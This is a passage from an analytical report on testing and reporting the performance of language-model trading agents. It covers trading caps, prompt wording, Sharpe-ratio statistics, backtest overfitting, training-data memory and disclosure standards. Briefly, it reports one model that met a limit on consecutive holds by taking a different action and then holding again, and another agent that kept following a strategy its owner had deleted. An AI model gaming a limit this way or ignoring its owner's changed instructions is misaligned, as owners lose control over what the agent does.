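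The simplest solution is to apply the cap only to orders that open or increase a position. FINRA's 90-day freeze has a similar exception, which lets customers buy shares to close a short position. The software has to check the exchange's record of what the agent holds, because a sale can increase a short position, as every sale did for the *TradeTrap* agent that lost 61 percent of its account.

Quotas on automatic orders can cause the same problem. Barton and colleagues report that an error involving such a quota caused the missing protective orders in the Hyperliquid fleet. The system had already opened the positions and could not retry the orders meant to protect them. The researchers recommend combining the two steps, so that a position opens only if its protection is in place.

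A minimum time between decisions can also delay an exit. Agents in this fleet ran on schedules of 15 minutes to four hours, although they could set conditions to wake them earlier. In the most volatile sixth of the fleet's positions, prices typically moved by about 1.75 percent in an hour. If moves grow with the square root of time, that is about 0.9 percent in 15 minutes and 3.5 percent in four hours. With leverage of 5, the four-hour move equals 17.5 percent of the collateral, so an agent that decides only every four hours needs a stop-loss that triggers without waiting for its next decision.

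### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

In both DX fleets, owners had a five-level setting for how often their agent should trade. In DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues found that agents at the lowest level traded on 2.8 percent of their turns and agents at the highest on 16.8 percent, which is very roughly 9 and 54 trades a day.

The setting was only guidance in the prompt, and the owner's high-priority instructions ranked above it. It still seems to have limited trading by agents whose owners pushed for more. At the lowest level, agents with insistent instructions traded on 3.95 percent of their turns, about 2.6 times the 1.51 percent rate for other agents, but still far below the rate at the highest level.

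In the Hyperliquid fleet, owners' written instructions routinely overrode the same setting, and agents traded far more often than it specified. Barton and colleagues conclude that builders should deliberately choose which control takes precedence, because owners treat the settings as commitments. Barton and colleagues describe the settings in DX Terminal Pro as constraints, but the 2.6-fold difference suggests that the settings strongly influence trading without strictly limiting it.

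The frequency setting was also related to liquidations on Hyperliquid. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents with lower settings ended in liquidation, compared with about 18 percent of positions at the highest setting. But instructions could override the setting, so it is a poor measure of how often these agents traded, and a hard cap on trades might not have had the same effect.

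#### Numbers that became targets

Precise limits in a prompt can backfire. Before DX Terminal Pro launched, Barton and colleagues tried telling agents to do nothing on at least a set share of their turns, with a different share for each activity level. The model treated these minimums as targets. Agents at the highest level traded on 8.3 percent of their turns, less than agents at level 4 (12.9 percent) or level 3 (10.7 percent). The researchers restored the intended order by replacing the numbers with comparisons in words.

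A limit on position size had a similar problem and increased the number of trades. Some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly 33%, and they traded on every turn to get back to it. Other agents developed their own trading rhythm and gave the number of turns since their last trade as a reason to trade again.

The order of the rules also mattered. In one version, the prompt listed the limits on pace before the exception that let high-priority instructions override them. The limits still accounted for 68.6 percent of the decisions not to trade. Putting the exception first fixed this.

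An agent may keep following an instruction after its owner deletes it. Barton and colleagues found an agent on Hyperliquid that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. An owner who replaces a limit with a stricter one therefore can't assume that the agent has stopped following the old one.

A model can also follow the wording of a limit but defeat its purpose. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trial in which Nof1 capped how many times in a row a model could hold. When the model reached the cap, it took a different action and then went back to holding.

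Enforcing limits in code avoids most of these problems, because the code can block an order however the model interprets the prompt. But code can only limit what it measures, so if it caps only the number of trades, an agent can make each trade larger, as A did. Position size therefore needs a cap too.

#### Limits nobody intended

The information in a prompt can restrict trading as much as a rule does. Agents on Hyperliquid could trade about 100 contracts, but their prompts highlighted only nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Barton and colleagues found that these nine received 46.5 percent of new positions, compared with 8.9 percent if agents had chosen at random. Large price moves could explain part of that, but agents also chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was nearly identical but not on the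 list. A builder who shortens such a list may unintentionally concentrate the agents' positions.

#### Does less trading improve results?

There is little direct evidence on what trading limits change. In a comparison of prompts for the Hyperliquid fleet, one that urged restraint in general terms scored slightly better than the alternatives. Barton and colleagues call this result provisional because they have had to retract similar findings before.

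The published figures for *EvolveTrade* and its comparison agents don't show a consistent link between turnover and returns. In all three months with GPT-5-mini, the design with the lowest turnover also had the lowest return after a 10 bp charge. This design had no research tools, which may explain its poor results better than its turnover does. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the design with the lowest turnover ranked first of five in one month, second in another and fourth in the third. None of these tests capped trading, so they can't show what effect a cap would have had.

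### How to test a cap

The experiment suggested earlier for trading frequency would also work for caps. Each copy of the agent would be randomly assigned a yearly cap, which for an agent like A could be 1,000, 500, 250 or 100 round trips, with another group left uncapped. Code should enforce the caps, spread the allowance evenly over the year and never block exits. All copies should have the same prompt and starting money.

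The owner can then plot each result against the cap. The likely patterns depend on how the agent responds to a tighter cap:

| Result | Drops trades at random | Drops its worst trades | Makes larger trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net return | Falls | Rises, then falls | Changes little |
| Maximum drawdown | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Average position | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| Loss share of the worst 5% of trades | Changes little | Changes little | Rises if only some trades grow |

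These patterns apply to an agent that was making money before the cap. If an agent loses money on its average trade, even dropping trades at random will improve its return. The owner should therefore also compare average profit per trade before and after the cap, which rises only if the agent has become more selective or is taking larger positions.

Each cap needs to be tested on several copies of the same agent, because identical agents can get quite different results. Barton and colleagues found that groups of agents with the same prompt template ended about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, two agents with the same instructions but schedules 15 minutes apart finished at −$88 and +$21. Running two groups with the same cap would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

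Changes in position size can be visible within days, while differences in return take weeks or longer. Before risking any money, the owner can also replay saved market situations at each cap and see whether the agent's decisions change. Barton and colleagues tested the settings in DX Terminal Pro this way, using 3,000 saved situations.

A separate log of refused orders should record each order's time, asset, price and size, and whether it would have opened or closed a position. The exchange's replies are a better source for this log than the software's success messages. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9 percent of the agents' tool calls failed even though the system reported delivering them successfully.

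The record also makes it possible to estimate what the refused trades would have earned, using the same exit rules for refused and accepted trades. If both groups would have done equally well, the agent isn't saving its allowance for its best trades. In the example where A's better trades earn $4.20 and its worse ones $1.00, a cap of 500 would produce 500 accepted and 500 refused trades in a year. The $3.20 difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error, so a full year of trading would be just enough to detect it.

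The plot should show refused exits separately. If exits are exempt from the cap, there should be none, so even one means the software misclassified an exit as a new position.

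## How much a short record can prove

Even a full year of trading would barely show whether a cap makes Agent A more selective, and most live records of trading agents last only weeks. In 30 trading days, A makes about 119 trades, which together earn $71 on average, with a standard deviation of $218. A therefore has a 37 percent chance of losing money over the period, compared with 50 percent for an agent with no edge.

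### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio calculated from a record is only an estimate of the agent's true ratio. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how large the error typically is. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error is

√[ (1 + S²/2) / n ]

Here S is the Sharpe ratio per day and n is the number of days. S² is tiny for daily returns, so the standard error is roughly 1/√n. Annualizing multiplies the error by √252, so for 30 trading days it is √(252/30), or 2.9. If an agent has an annualized ratio of 2 after 30 days, about the length of the Hong Kong currency trial, the 95 percent interval for its true ratio runs from −3.7 to 7.7.

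The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, however often the agent trades. An agent with a true ratio of 1 needs four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. Even then, about half of such agents would fall short through bad luck. It takes about eight years for 80 percent of them to exceed two standard errors. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list ignoring this problem as one of five common errors.

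The formula assumes that one period's return doesn't influence the next. Lo found that this assumption can overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65 percent. When good and bad months tend to come in runs, yearly results vary more than the monthly volatility suggests.

Lopsided returns need a different formula, which Lopez de Prado (2017) credits to Mertens:

√[ (1 − gS + (k − 1)S²/4) / n ]

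Here g is the skewness and k is the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme results are and equals 3 for a bell curve. Negative skewness makes the standard error larger when S is positive, so an agent with rare large losses needs a longer record to demonstrate skill.

This correction doesn't protect the owner of Agent B. In the year without its large loss, B has a Sharpe ratio of 4.0. The correction raises the standard error from 1.2 to 1.9, but the ratio is still more than two standard errors above zero. The formula is rough with only 20 trades, and it can't account for a loss that isn't in the record.

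### Trades that share a market day

Agent A's 1,000 trades look like much better evidence than B's 20, but they aren't 1,000 independent observations. If A buys four stocks on a morning when the whole market then falls, it will probably lose on all four for the same reason. With m trades a day and a correlation of ρ between trades made on the same day,

effective number of trades = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

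If A's same-day trades have a correlation of 0.3, its 1,000 trades are worth about 526 independent ones.

Barton and colleagues found that intervals based on individual positions in the Hyperliquid fleet were about 2.5 times too narrow. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the fleet's 6,400 positions contained roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The fleet closed about 136 positions a day, so an average correlation of only 0.04 between positions closed on the same day would be enough to cause this difference.

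The remedy is to treat each day as one observation. A day's total is the combined profit or loss of all positions opened that day. The standard error of the average daily total is the standard deviation of these totals divided by the square root of the number of days. For A, a correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation of a daily total from $40 to $55. If positions stay open for several days, results from neighbouring days overlap, so weekly totals are safer. Adding more agents doesn't add days. DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 accounts all traded through the same 21 days.

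Barton and colleagues applied this method to 23 groups of agents, sorted by trading style, prompt or starting date. None was clearly profitable. The closest had an average return of 22.6 basis points per position, with an interval from −0.2 to 47.0 basis points. The researchers also withdrew two earlier claims to have found the only profitable group, after checking which days each group had traded on.

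#### What a cap does to the evidence

A trading limit can make evidence much slower to collect. A's average profit is $0.60 per trade with a standard deviation of $20, so it takes about 4,400 independent trades for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero. A would need 4.4 years to make that many trades at its normal pace, and almost 18 years under a cap of 250 trades a year if it drops trades at random.

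The cap has the opposite effect if it makes A choose its trades well. If those trades earn $2.20 each after costs, the owner needs only about 330 observations, which A would collect in 16 months even under the cap. But the owner can't know in advance which of these cases applies, and a capped agent also makes fewer trades, so a rare large loss is less likely to show up in its record.

### The best of a hundred

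The calculations so far apply to a single agent tested once. In practice, developers try many versions and publish the best. An owner who tries five prompts on each of four models, with each of five stock lists, has run 100 trials, possibly without thinking of them as trials.

If none of the 100 versions has any skill and their results are independent, the best one is expected to score about 2.5 standard errors above zero. The table converts this into annualized Sharpe ratios:

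| Length of record | Standard error | Expected best of 10 without skill | Expected best of 100 without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| One year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Four years | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Versions that make similar trades count as fewer independent trials, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower. Even so, a six-week contest between ten models can easily produce a winner with a very high Sharpe ratio but no skill.

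Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that even a simple moving-average rule has at least five adjustable settings, which produce billions of combinations across thousands of securities. A test's 5 percent chance of a false positive applies only if the researcher runs it once.

Checking the same result repeatedly has a similar effect. As data came in, one of Barton and colleagues' p-values (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. A researcher who stopped at the first or third reading would have reported a discovery. In the same fleet, agents' rankings had a correlation of only 0.02 from one period to the next, so moving money to recent winners would have been close to choosing at random.

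#### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both selection and lopsided returns. It replaces zero with a higher threshold, the score that the best of N unskilled trials would be expected to reach:

S₀ = √V × [0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))]

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[ (S − S₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − gS + (k − 1)S²/4) ]

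V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, e is about 2.718, Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a value, and Z⁻¹ is its inverse. The inputs are the chosen agent's Sharpe ratio, the number of returns, their skewness and kurtosis, the number of independent trials, and V. All the Sharpe ratios must be per period, not annualized.

Suppose an agent has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2 after one year of daily returns that follow a bell curve. If the agent was the only version tried, the threshold is zero and the result is 0.98. If it was the best of 100 independent versions whose annualized Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 2.5 and the result falls to 0.30.

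The 0.30 is the probability that an agent whose true ratio equalled the threshold would have scored lower than this one did. People often misread such figures as the probability that the agent has skill. The number of independent trials is also hard to establish. A developer who forgets 80 of 100 experiments will get a probability that is too high, while 100 slightly different prompts may amount to only a few independent trials.

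#### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues' alternative needs the returns of every version tried, over the same dates, but not an estimate of N. The procedure divides the dates into equal blocks and uses half the blocks to choose the best version. It then checks how that version ranks in the other half, and repeats this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. fynance's *pbo*, an open-source implementation, uses 16 blocks by default, which gives 12,870 splits.

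The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the version chosen in one half of the data ranks below the median in the other half. If the share is around 50 percent, choosing the best version is no better than picking one at random. If it is close to zero, the chosen version tends to rank above the median in the other half too, but it may still lose money if every version does.

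Many developers set aside the last part of their data and test the chosen version on it once. Bailey and colleagues object that researchers usually know what markets did in that period, and that the test doesn't account for the number of versions tried. They also cite advice against using it with fewer than 1,000 observations, about four years of daily returns.

None of these corrections accounts for a language model's memory of the backtest period. If the model has memorized what happened throughout that period, its best version may do well in both halves of every split. The probability of overfitting will then be low, but the profits will still disappear in live trading.

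### Models that remember the test period

A language model learns from text that describes past markets, including which shares rose and why. When an agent trades in a simulation of a period before its model's training cutoff (the date the training data ends), it may recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five agents, including TradingAgents and an older design called FinMem. All used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8 and 13.4 percent, but after the cutoff the agents' returns were 50 to 72 percent lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower.

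An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. All five agents did worse in 2024 than in 2021, but they used the same model and stocks in the same two periods, so this is closer to one comparison than five. They may have done better in 2021 for some reason other than the model's memory of that period. Testing a model with a later training cutoff on both periods would help separate these explanations, because its 2024 results should improve if memory is the cause.

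The paper also overstates its results. It says returns collapse to "a statistical zero", but the agents kept 28 to 50 percent of their returns. In another of its tests, from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents beat buy-and-hold on all six assets, including Apple, Tesla and bitcoin. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost every agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff, although one year and six assets are too small a sample to prove skill.

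Other experiments in the paper give more direct evidence of memory:

- GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 answered 2,000 questions about markets in 2022 and early 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a certain day. Average scores ranged from 85 percent on prices to 93 percent on the effects of events.
- When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the five agents received, 69 to 82 percent of predictions stayed the same. Some should have stayed the same, however, and there was no comparison with dates after the cutoff.
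- Two small models trained on data that included the test period improved from 52 and 55 percent accuracy to 72 and 77 percent. On unseen data, their accuracy fell by about a fifth.

The training experiment is the most convincing of these, because it changed what the models had seen and measured the effect. It shows how memory can improve a backtest while making real forecasts worse.

Hiding names and dates, as rta-bench-1 and KTD-Fin did, makes recall harder. Testing only on data from after the training cutoff is safer, but it leaves only a short record. A model whose training data ended six months ago has at most six months of clean history, and its owner will probably have replaced it by the time it has four years.

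### Two decades of stocks

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, instead accepted the risk that models would remember the test period, in exchange for a much longer test. Their framework, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks. It includes companies that later left the stock market, because testing only companies still listed today would make strategies look better.

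The original evaluations of FinMem and another published agent, FinAgent, covered five or six assets over six months. A later study tested both agents again, starting with the period in which FinMem had reportedly earned 61.8 percent on Tesla. This time FinMem earned 19.9 percent with GPT-4o mini and 5.3 percent with GPT-4o. Both results beat holding Tesla, which lost 20.5 percent, but on Amazon, Netflix and Microsoft simpler methods often did as well or better.

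In the longer test, a fixed rule chose five stocks from the S&P 500 each year, and the agents traded each stock separately, using GPT-4o mini. These are average results for two of the four selection rules:

| | Random stocks: Sharpe | Yearly return | Maximum drawdown | Recent winners: Sharpe | Yearly return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 35.1% | 0.38 | 9.9% | 32.6% |
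| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 24.2% | 0.03 | 3.6% | 23.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 28.1% | 0.10 | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| ARIMA, a statistical forecast from past prices | 0.26 | 6.9% | 21.7% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 18.3% |

FinAgent had the highest return on recent winners, but its average Sharpe ratio was far below that of buy-and-hold. A few stocks with very large gains could explain this, because they raise the average return much more than the average ratio. FinAgent's alpha on these stocks was 6.6 percent a year, with a p-value of 0.35, so it could easily be luck. Both agents had smaller drawdowns than buy-and-hold, but so did ARIMA, which also had a better Sharpe ratio.

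Memory should have helped the agents, since most or all of the test period came before the model's cutoff. They still trailed buy-and-hold, which makes the negative result stronger. The result also suggests that memory doesn't always produce large profits, perhaps because a small model retains less about ordinary companies in 2006 than about Nvidia in 2022.

Some of the paper's other conclusions have less support. Li, Kim and colleagues say the agents take too much risk in falling markets, which they define as years when the S&P 500 lost at least 20 percent. Only 2008 clearly qualifies. They also report very small p-values for the agents' shortfall, but these may overstate the certainty because the same market movements affect all stocks traded in a given year. The test doesn't cover newer models or agents that manage a whole portfolio.

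### Different results from the same agent

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different trades. Small differences can then grow, because each trade changes the next prompt.

Li, Kim and colleagues may have mistaken this kind of variation, or a difference in setup, for the effect of a longer test. They note that FinMem's reported return on Microsoft changed from 23.3 percent to −22.0 percent when the test period was extended by two months. An account that went from the first return to the second would have fallen by 37 percent, but the maximum drawdown reported for the longer test is only 29 percent. The two returns must therefore come from different runs, and they appear in separate papers by overlapping research teams.

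Repeated runs show how much of a result comes from the agent's own randomness. In rta-bench-1, two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average, so the standard deviation of a single run was probably about 4.6 points. The average of five runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Repeating runs need not be expensive, since Li, Kim and colleagues estimate that their longer tests cost about $700 in model fees.

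But no number of runs over the same month can show how the agent would do in the next one.

### Live trials and backtests

In a live trial, the agent can't have seen future market data, because that data doesn't exist yet. If the agent trades real money, its fills and costs are real too. But nobody can run the same weeks again with a different prompt, and a trial long enough to be conclusive would last longer than most models stay in use. A company can also still select its results by starting 20 live agents and advertising the best one.

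Backtests can cover decades and run as often as the budget allows, but repeated tuning, unrealistic fills and training data from the test period can distort the results. These faults mostly make an agent look better than it is, so a bad backtest is usually more informative than a good one. If an agent can't beat an index fund even in a period its model's training data may cover, there is little reason to expect it to do so with real money.

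It makes sense to reject weak agents with backtests first, then test the remaining one in a live trial. Before the trial starts, the owner should fix the prompt, model, performance measure and end date so that the trial counts as a single attempt.

### Losses a short record can't rule out

If a certain kind of loss hasn't happened in n independent trades or days, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 30 days without such a loss, the chance of one could be as high as 10 percent a day. After a year without one, it could still be 1.2 percent a day, or about three such losses a year. Agent B, which makes two or three trades in 30 trading days, has an almost 90 percent chance of showing no large loss over that period.

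Even this calculation assumes that the future resembles the record. A month of calm trading gives almost no evidence about how an agent would fare in a crash in which prices jump past stop-losses, buyers disappear, or many agents with the same model sell the same coin. It also can't show whether a small edge will last, or whether the agent has been earning steady gains by taking on the risk of a large loss that hasn't happened yet.

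Some risks are visible much sooner. A few weeks are enough to measure an agent's turnover, fees, leverage and position sizes. The owner can also calculate what a large price move would do to the agent's open positions before one happens. On the day Agent B opens its first $10,000 position, its owner can work out that an 18 percent fall would cost $1,800.

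## What a performance report should contain

Even a report on a new agent can include its turnover, fees and position sizes. Many published studies omit some of these figures, along with details readers need to check the reported return.

### What studies disclose now

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading from 2022 to 2026. Thirteen described trading systems, and the rest were a benchmark, two market simulators and two design proposals. The reviewers checked how well each study documented six things:

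| | Studies it applies to | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and orders | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model might remember | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of the final version, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results for several market periods | 14 | 4 or 6 | 8 or 6 | 2 |

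The last row has two counts because the review gives four studies in its text but six in its table, which adds FinCon and TiMi. Four is the better figure because the text gives reasons for excluding those two: FinCon tested a single volatile period, and TiMi's four cases differ by asset pair, not by period.

The zeros partly reflect a strict standard. A study counted as fully documented on costs only if it gave figures for commission and at least one other cost in every experiment where costs mattered. MarketSenseAI, which deducts 5 bp per trade, counts as only partly documented. Xu and colleagues picked their sample by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how common these documentation gaps are across the field, and a gap doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

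FinMem chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test. FinCon considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so a company that dropped out of the news during the test was less likely to qualify. Nobody has measured how much either choice raised the reported returns. Of the ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

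Yao and Zheng audited 30 studies from January 2023 to May 2026, with a looser standard that also counted partial information:

| | Studies with at least partial information |
|---|---|
| Execution timing | 26 of 30 |
| Dates of the test, or controls on future information | 25 of 30 |
| A clearly separate test period | 21 of 30 |
| Code, prompts, data or other materials | 18 of 30 |
| Costs or turnover | 14 of 30 |

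Only 7 of the 26 studies state clearly when orders fill. The audit counts costs and turnover together, so it doesn't show how many studies report each one. All 14 studies in that count give only partial information.

The two audits checked seven of the same studies for cost information and disagreed on two, FinAgent and CryptoTrade, where Xu and colleagues found partial information and Yao and Zheng found none. Such counts can depend heavily on the method. Xia and colleagues found explicit costs in 47 of the 80 studies they surveyed, but these included only 1 of the 19 studies from their first search, compared with 46 of the 61 from a later one. They don't treat the difference as a trend, because the searches used different databases and the reviewers coded the two groups differently.

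Unclear timing can matter as much as missing costs. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one assumption at a time in stock backtests covering 2016 to 2024. In the reference version, orders filled at the next day's opening price. Filling them at the same day's open, while using information from later that day, produced large and stable increases in measured performance. The inflation was selective, so readers can't correct for unclear timing by subtracting a standard amount from every backtest.

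### What the proposed standards ask for

Xia and colleagues propose seven guidelines, Yao and Zheng propose a nine-item checklist, and Xu and colleagues list seven decisions with the records needed to check each one. A dash means the standard doesn't name the item.

| | Xia and colleagues | Yao and Zheng | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assets, and how chosen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When information became available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
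| When orders fill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commission and spread or slippage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market impact | Yes | – | Yes |
| Turnover | – | In their conclusion | Yes |
| Cost of running the model | Separate advice | – | Yes |
| Limits on leverage | Yes | – | – |
| The model's training cutoff | – | – | Yes |
| Versions tried and rejected | – | – | Yes |
| Repeated runs | Random seeds | Random seeds or retries | Results of every run |
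| Drawdown | – | – | Yes |
| Loss share of the worst trades | – | – | – |

All three standards cover the basic conditions of a test but include much less about the risks the test revealed. Only Xu and colleagues ask for drawdown, and none of the standards includes how much of the loss came from a few trades. A study of Agent B could complete Yao and Zheng's whole checklist without mentioning the $1,800 loss.

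A log of every trade would let readers calculate the loss share themselves. Xia and colleagues rate costs, timing and choice of assets as essential for a study of a complete trading agent, but only recommend code and decision logs. That standard is reasonable for judging whether a backtest was fair but too lenient for judging risk, because a reader who has only monthly returns can't tell one large loss from many small ones.

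According to the conclusion quoted by harbourfrontquant, the six reporting protocols in *The Alpha Illusion* let readers tell whether a study offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a system ready for real money or evidence of autonomous trading ability. Each of these claims needs its own level of evidence, so a report should state which one it is making before giving any results.

Xu and colleagues also want researchers to commit to the main measure, the benchmark, the length of the test and the permitted tuning in a dated document before the final test. In their example of counting trials, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions, and running each five times makes 60 results. A researcher who picks the version with the best average has chosen from 12 candidates, but one who publishes the best single run has chosen from 60. The researcher should report which of these they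 did.

### Rules for human managers

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are voluntary rules for investment firms from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. A firm that claims to comply must group all fee-paying accounts it manages with the same strategy and report their combined return. Accounts that have closed stay in the historical record. This prevents a firm from advertising only its best account, and the same rule would stop a company from starting 20 agents and publishing only the best one's results.

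GIPS reports start with at least five years of results, or the whole record if it is shorter, and build up to ten. They compare the returns with a benchmark, give the three-year volatility of both once there are enough monthly returns, and explain any significant use of leverage or short positions. Firms may not combine simulated and real results in one record. But GIPS doesn't require maximum drawdown or turnover, so a report that only met its requirements would leave out much of what an agent's owner needs to know.

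The word "gross" can also mislead. Under GIPS, a gross return is calculated after trading costs but before the manager's fee. If an adviser ran Agent A for a yearly fee of 1 percent of the starting account, the agent's GIPS gross return would be 6 percent and its net return 5 percent. Neither figure would show that A earned 26 percent before trading costs or that it paid $2,000 to trade. A report on an agent should therefore list the costs deducted from each return.

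The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) sets out the current, legally binding US rule for advertising by investment advisers, who may show a gross return only if they show the net return at least as prominently. According to Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies Marketing Rules for Investment Advisers*, both returns must cover the last one, five and ten years, or the life of the portfolio if it is younger. These fixed periods make it harder to choose a flattering start date, but private funds are exempt from them.

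The rule also restricts the advertising of backtests, which it treats as hypothetical performance. It applies to advisers, so a researcher who publishes a paper or an owner who posts results online doesn't have to follow it.

SEC staff are less strict about risk measures. In *Marketing Compliance*, a set of answers to common questions, they explain that advisers may show certain portfolio characteristics, which can include a Sharpe ratio, before fees as long as the advertisement also gives the whole portfolio's gross and net returns. Reports on trading agents should give the Sharpe ratio net of trading costs, because agent A's is 4.1 before those costs and 0.95 after them.

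Advisers also have to decide whose fees to deduct, since a new client may pay more than earlier ones did. *New Year New Marketing Rule FAQs* (Dial, 2026) describes staff guidance from January 2026 that sets no automatic rule on the use of model fees, which are assumed rather than paid. An agent's report has the same problem when its readers use different brokers. The break-even cost helps because each reader can compare it with their own costs.

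### A one-page report for agents A and B

The report below combines these requirements with the measures of hidden risk. "Estimated" marks figures that depend on an assumption about the trades, and "unknown" marks what the example does not specify.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | One year, 252 trading days | One year, 252 trading days |
| **Market** | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Return before trading costs** | 26% | 8% |
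| **Return after trading costs** | 6% | 6% |
| **Trades** (positions opened and fully closed) | 1,000 | 20 |
| **Turnover** (value opened / starting account) | 200 | 20 |
| **Trading costs** | $2,000, or 5 bp per side | $200, or 5 bp per side |
| **Break-even cost** | 6.5 bp per side | 20 bp per side |
| **Cost of running the model** | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Maximum drawdown** | About 8%, estimated | 14.6% to 24.4%, from closed trades only |
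| **Longest drawdown** | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Loss share of the worst 5% of trades** | About 29%, estimated | 75% |
| **Highest leverage** | About 0.8, estimated | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| **Limits in force** | None | None |
| **Orders that limits blocked** | None | None |
| **Passive portfolio with the same exposure** | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Runs** | 1 | 1 |
| **Versions tried** | Unknown | Unknown |
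| **95% interval for the net return** | −6% to 18%, estimated | −34% to 46%, very rough |

The two agents still have the same return, but a reader can now see that A's return depends on low trading costs and B's on avoiding another large loss.

B's drawdown and leverage appear as ranges because the example doesn't specify the order of B's trades. If all four losses come first, the account falls to $7,560 and B's next $10,000 position is 1.3 times the account. A real report would have the trade dates, so it would give one figure for each measure. It would also value open positions at least daily. That isn't possible in the example, so B's true drawdown could be larger than 24.4 percent.

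A's leverage of 0.8 assumes that it never holds more than four $2,000 positions at once. A real report should take the highest leverage from the account's record, not from the average or the limit in the prompt. An agent that usually holds half its money in cash could still have used leverage of 10 for one afternoon.

The missing benchmark is the most serious gap. Suppose both agents held only long positions and had 79 percent of their money in the market and the rest in cash. If the market returned 10 percent and cash earned 4 percent, a passive portfolio with the same split would have returned 8.7 percent, more than either agent. An agent that also takes short positions needs a benchmark based on its long positions minus its short ones.

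One passive benchmark may not be enough. Wang recommends comparing each agent with an index fund, an equal-weight portfolio of the stocks it may buy, and a simple trend-following rule. The equal-weight portfolio shows how much of the return came from the list of stocks chosen before the agent made any decisions. Wang also advises people who fund agents to ask for the agent's alpha and the share of its account held in stocks. Builders should report what information the agent trades on.

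The intervals in the last row show that one year of results proves little. A's interval assumes that its 1,000 trades are independent. If trades made on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to between −11 and 23 percent. B's interval comes from 20 very uneven results, so its exact limits are unreliable, but B clearly could have had a much better or much worse year with the same strategy. Neither interval corrects for the number of versions tried, which the owner has to record during development because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

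When an agent has a cap, the row on limits needs to show the cap and what it blocked, because a cap that never blocked anything can't explain a small drawdown. For an agent like A with a cap of 500 trades, the entry might be "500 new positions a year; 500 orders blocked; no exits blocked".

Barton and colleagues offer a good model for separating strong findings from weak ones. They call a headline claim "firm" only if they registered the analysis, grouped the uncertainty by day, and the result held when they removed parts of the system or data. They call narrower or more qualified claims "provisional". By this standard, B's 75 percent loss share is a fact about the past year, but a claim that B will lose $1,800 once every 20 trades would be provisional at best.

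### Three charts

The first chart should show the equity curve, with the drawdown in a second panel below it on the same dates. The lower panel starts at zero and shows how far the account is below its previous peak. If B's four losses come together in the middle of the year, the lower line drops to −21.2 percent and is still below zero at the end. A reader who sees only the upper panel may notice the final profit and miss that the account has not returned to its peak. The upper panel should include the passive benchmark and mark the dates when anyone changed the model, the prompt or the limits.

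Another chart should plot net return against the cost per side. A's line starts higher than B's but falls ten times as steeply, and the two cross at 5 bp, the cost the agents paid. A horizontal line for the passive benchmark would show the cost at which each agent stops beating it.

If the owner also reruns the agent at each cost, the chart should show the new results as separate points. A large gap between the points and the line would show that the agent changes its behaviour when costs change.

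The last chart shows results at different trading caps, with net return in one panel and maximum drawdown in another. It should show every run as its own point, because an average would hide how much the runs differ. An owner who has tested only one cap should leave this chart out.

### Objections to longer reports

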